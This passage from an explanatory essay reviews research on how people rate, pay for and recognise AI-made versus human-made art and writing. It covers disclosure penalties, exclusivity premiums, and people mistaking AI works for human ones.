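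A single AI-labelled picture therefore didn't put people off artistic careers. The only statistically significant difference was between people who saw a picture labelled as human-made and people who saw no picture, a comparison the researchers had not planned. If that difference holds up, AI pictures could reduce support for artists indirectly, because people whose feeds fill up with them would see fewer pictures they credit to a person. Those pictures seem to increase support slightly.

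Neither team measured how people respond to an original after seeing many imitations of it. To test Hoel's claim, researchers could show some people hundreds of AI pictures in the Ghibli style over several weeks, show others the same number in different styles, and then ask everyone to watch *Totoro*. If half of each group waited several months before watching, researchers could also learn whether any loss of feeling wears off, as it does with a repeated word, or lasts, as it might with hold music.

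The loss of bookmarks on Pixiv can't replace such a test because it has more than one possible explanation. Viewers may have tired of the characters that AI users copied most, or they may have liked the human drawings as much as before but had more pictures to divide their time between.

### What an AI label costs

Far more research has looked at the disclosure penalty, the drop in people's ratings of a work when they are told that AI made it. In the experiment by Malecki and colleagues, appreciation of the same pictures averaged 4.93 out of 7 when they were labeled as human-made and 4.32 when they were labeled as AI-made, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

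The Columbia team had found a smaller drop on a similar rating scale in their first experiment, in which 119 people rated 28 pictures with random labels. AI labels lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, and ratings of how expensive a picture looked by 0.45 points. More than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told AI pictures from human ones without the labels. In the team's last experiment, people estimated that a painting was worth 62 per cent less when it had an AI label.

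The most thorough research is on writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments, which Dolan (2026) summarises in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Between March 2023 and June 2024, 27,491 people read a poem or a story and rated it. Within each experiment, groups read the same texts but were told different things about who had written them. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling readers that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, which would take a score of 5 out of 7 down to about 4.7.

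The three researchers tried to eliminate the penalty by varying the topic, point of view and emotional tone, and by replacing human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its logic and coherence. They also had people read articles about how capable AI is, and gave the program a name and a gender. Dolan reports that none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

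Describing the work as a collaboration did not help either. Their final experiment used five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. Readers found a story less appealing when told that an AI model had written it, and the drop was nearly the same when they were told that a person had written it with an AI model. The Columbia team had found a milder reaction to paintings, with joint work scoring between human and AI work. If the result for stories is typical of books, a novelist who admits to a little help from AI could lose as much appeal as one who admits that AI wrote the whole book.

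An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect. A single experiment can miss an average penalty as small as 6.2 per cent, and attitudes may also have changed as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off. The later result rests on much more data, but its last experiment was in June 2024, and Michigan Ross says it is an open question whether the penalty will last as people get used to AI writing.

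Readers seem to rate AI-labelled writing lower because they find it less authentic. In every experiment that included a question about authenticity, the answers statistically accounted for the penalty. But readers answered that question after seeing the label, so calling a story inauthentic may just be another way of saying they liked it less. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes related experiments in which people felt less awe at art they believed was AI-made, and less empathy for the people it showed. This suggests that a label can change how people experience a work as well as how they rate it.

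### Lower ratings, but the same price

A lower rating reduces an author's income only if readers also pay less or choose other work. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. In December 2024, they recruited 654 Americans and gave them the same short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in the style of Jason Brown. The researchers told half of the readers that GPT-4 wrote it and let the other half assume that Brown was the author.

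The story stopped halfway through. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A computer picked an amount at random, and only readers who had offered at least that much got the ending, in exchange for the amount the computer picked. Under these rules, people do best by stating what the ending is really worth to them, because a lower offer could lose them the ending at an amount they would have accepted, and a higher one could make them give up more than they wanted to.

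The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with large drops for authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent, and their willingness to work by less than 2 per cent. Readers in the AI group spent about 2 per cent less time on the first half. None of these last three differences was statistically significant.

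About 37 per cent of readers told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, yet they offered about the same amount for the ending. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much extra people will spend on human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about effort and creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work.

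The experiment is better at ruling out a large loss than a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If that relationship also applied to the drop in ratings caused by the label, the AI group would have offered about 1.3 cents less. The sample is probably too small to detect that difference, though it would be 7 per cent of the average offer of about 18 cents.

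People also made their offers in the middle of the story, when they already wanted to know what happened next. A label may matter more to somebody deciding whether to start. They also had no other story to choose, as a customer in a bookshop would. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) suggests that a direct choice can reveal a preference for human art that separate ratings miss. In one experiment 250 people rated artworks on a scale, and in another 102 people chose between two works. A reader might be willing to pay as much for an AI story as for a human one and still choose the human one when both are available.

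Larger stakes would help too. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for an experiment in Britain, describes auctions in which each person can spend £12 on prints or on mugs with haiku. Some participants learn that humans made all the art or poetry on offer, and others learn that AI made it. The researchers planned to use only works whose origin people can't guess, and to match human and AI works by what people would pay for them without labels. A difference in bids would then come from what people know about the maker. But each participant sees only one kind of work, so this design also doesn't test how people choose between human and AI work directly.

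### Having the only copy

Imas's view that people want what others can't have rests partly on experiments. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people will pay more for a good when others are barred from getting it. In one experiment, offers roughly doubled when people learned that a random selection of others would have no chance to buy the product. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. Because the selection was random, they also couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from it.

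Imas and Graelin Mandel ran experiments to test whether AI weakens this effect. People bid for physical art prints after being told how much AI had been involved and how many copies existed, and these descriptions varied. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. He thinks AI involvement makes a picture feel reproducible, however few copies there are.

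These percentages measure an exclusivity premium, the extra people pay for something because others can't have it. They don't show how much more people pay for human art overall, which also depends on what they bid when there are many copies. The table gives three invented cases, each with a human-made print that sells for $10 when there are many copies.

| AI print, one of many | AI print, only copy | Human print, only copy |
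|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $7.26 | $14.40 |
| $10.00 | $12.10 | $14.40 |
| $12.00 | $14.52 | $14.40 |

In the first case, the only copy of the human print is worth almost twice as much as the only copy of the AI print, but most of that gap existed before the prints were made exclusive. In the third case, the AI print is still worth slightly more, although it gained less from being unique. All three cases are consistent with exclusivity raising the value of the human print by 44 per cent and the AI print by 21 per cent.

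The exclusivity premium matters mainly to painters, printmakers and others in the relational sector, because people who live by selling copies can't earn it. Mass imitation might reduce the premium even for those who can. If anyone can generate a picture in a painter's style, buyers may start to feel that her unique canvas is reproducible too. The experiment with prints can't settle this, because it varied AI's part in making the print, not the number of imitations in circulation.

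### When people have to guess

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants whether a person or a machine had made a work, and participants mostly believed them. Outside the laboratory, a label can change how people respond only if they see it and trust it. Amazon doesn't tell customers which books contain AI text, and listeners in Deezer's survey mostly couldn't pick out the AI songs. People who don't know a work's origin may guess, and their guesses depend partly on whether they like the work.

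The best evidence comes from a test that Alexander ran on his blog in 2024, a few months before the Ghibli pictures. He mixed 24 human-made pictures with 26 AI-generated ones and asked readers to tell them apart. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Participants also named their favourite picture. Of those who had judged whether their favourite was human-made, 76.6 per cent thought it was. Only 54.6 per cent of people with other favourites thought so about the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and the most popular favourite, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made.

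Disliking AI art gave people little protection from this mistake.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of those, believed a human made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% |

People who disliked AI art chose AI-made favourites less often than others did, but when they chose one, they were more likely to believe a human had made it. This was partly because they chose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone, and partly because they were more likely than others to judge the same picture human-made. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37 per cent picked an AI-made favourite and believed a human had made it.

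The test was harder than spotting AI pictures in ordinary scrolling, because Alexander had left out those with obvious faults such as mangled hands. People named their favourites after making all their guesses, so they may have guessed that a picture was human because they loved it, or loved it more because they already thought it was human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of calling the poem human. The same was true of AI-written poems, which scored higher on average than those by human poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson. Since the ratings came first, liking a poem may well have influenced the guess, though readers could also have suspected who wrote it as they read.

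The advantage that labels give human work is much smaller when people have to guess which works are AI-made. In Alexander's test, people judged 58 per cent of the AI pictures and 37 per cent of the human ones to be AI work. Suppose that suspecting AI lowers a rating by the same 6.2 per cent as being told a work is AI-made, which is plausible because the two effects were of similar size for the poems. On average, AI pictures would then lose 3.6 per cent, and human pictures would lose 2.3 per cent because some are mistaken for AI work. The human advantage would shrink from 6.2 percentage points to 1.3.

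People may even prefer AI work when it isn't labeled. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between a human-made picture and an AI-generated one without being told which was which. They tended to prefer the AI-generated pictures, although another group could identify the AI-generated pictures more often than chance.

Close imitation may threaten even writers with a distinctive style. In the *Kadrey* case, Judge Chhabria speculated that a well-known author's style makes readers less likely to substitute AI-generated writing for the author's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) argues the opposite, because readers preferred writing by AI models trained on authors' books to writing by expert humans.

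Machine imitation threatens Studio Ghibli less than most. Nobody watching *Totoro* wonders whether a machine made it, so the film keeps whatever extra value people place on human work, and comparison with the imitations may even help it. An unknown illustrator who draws by hand in a similar style is far more exposed. Before March 2025, a stranger who saw one of her pictures would probably have assumed that a person drew it, but now he may think it was made with a filter.
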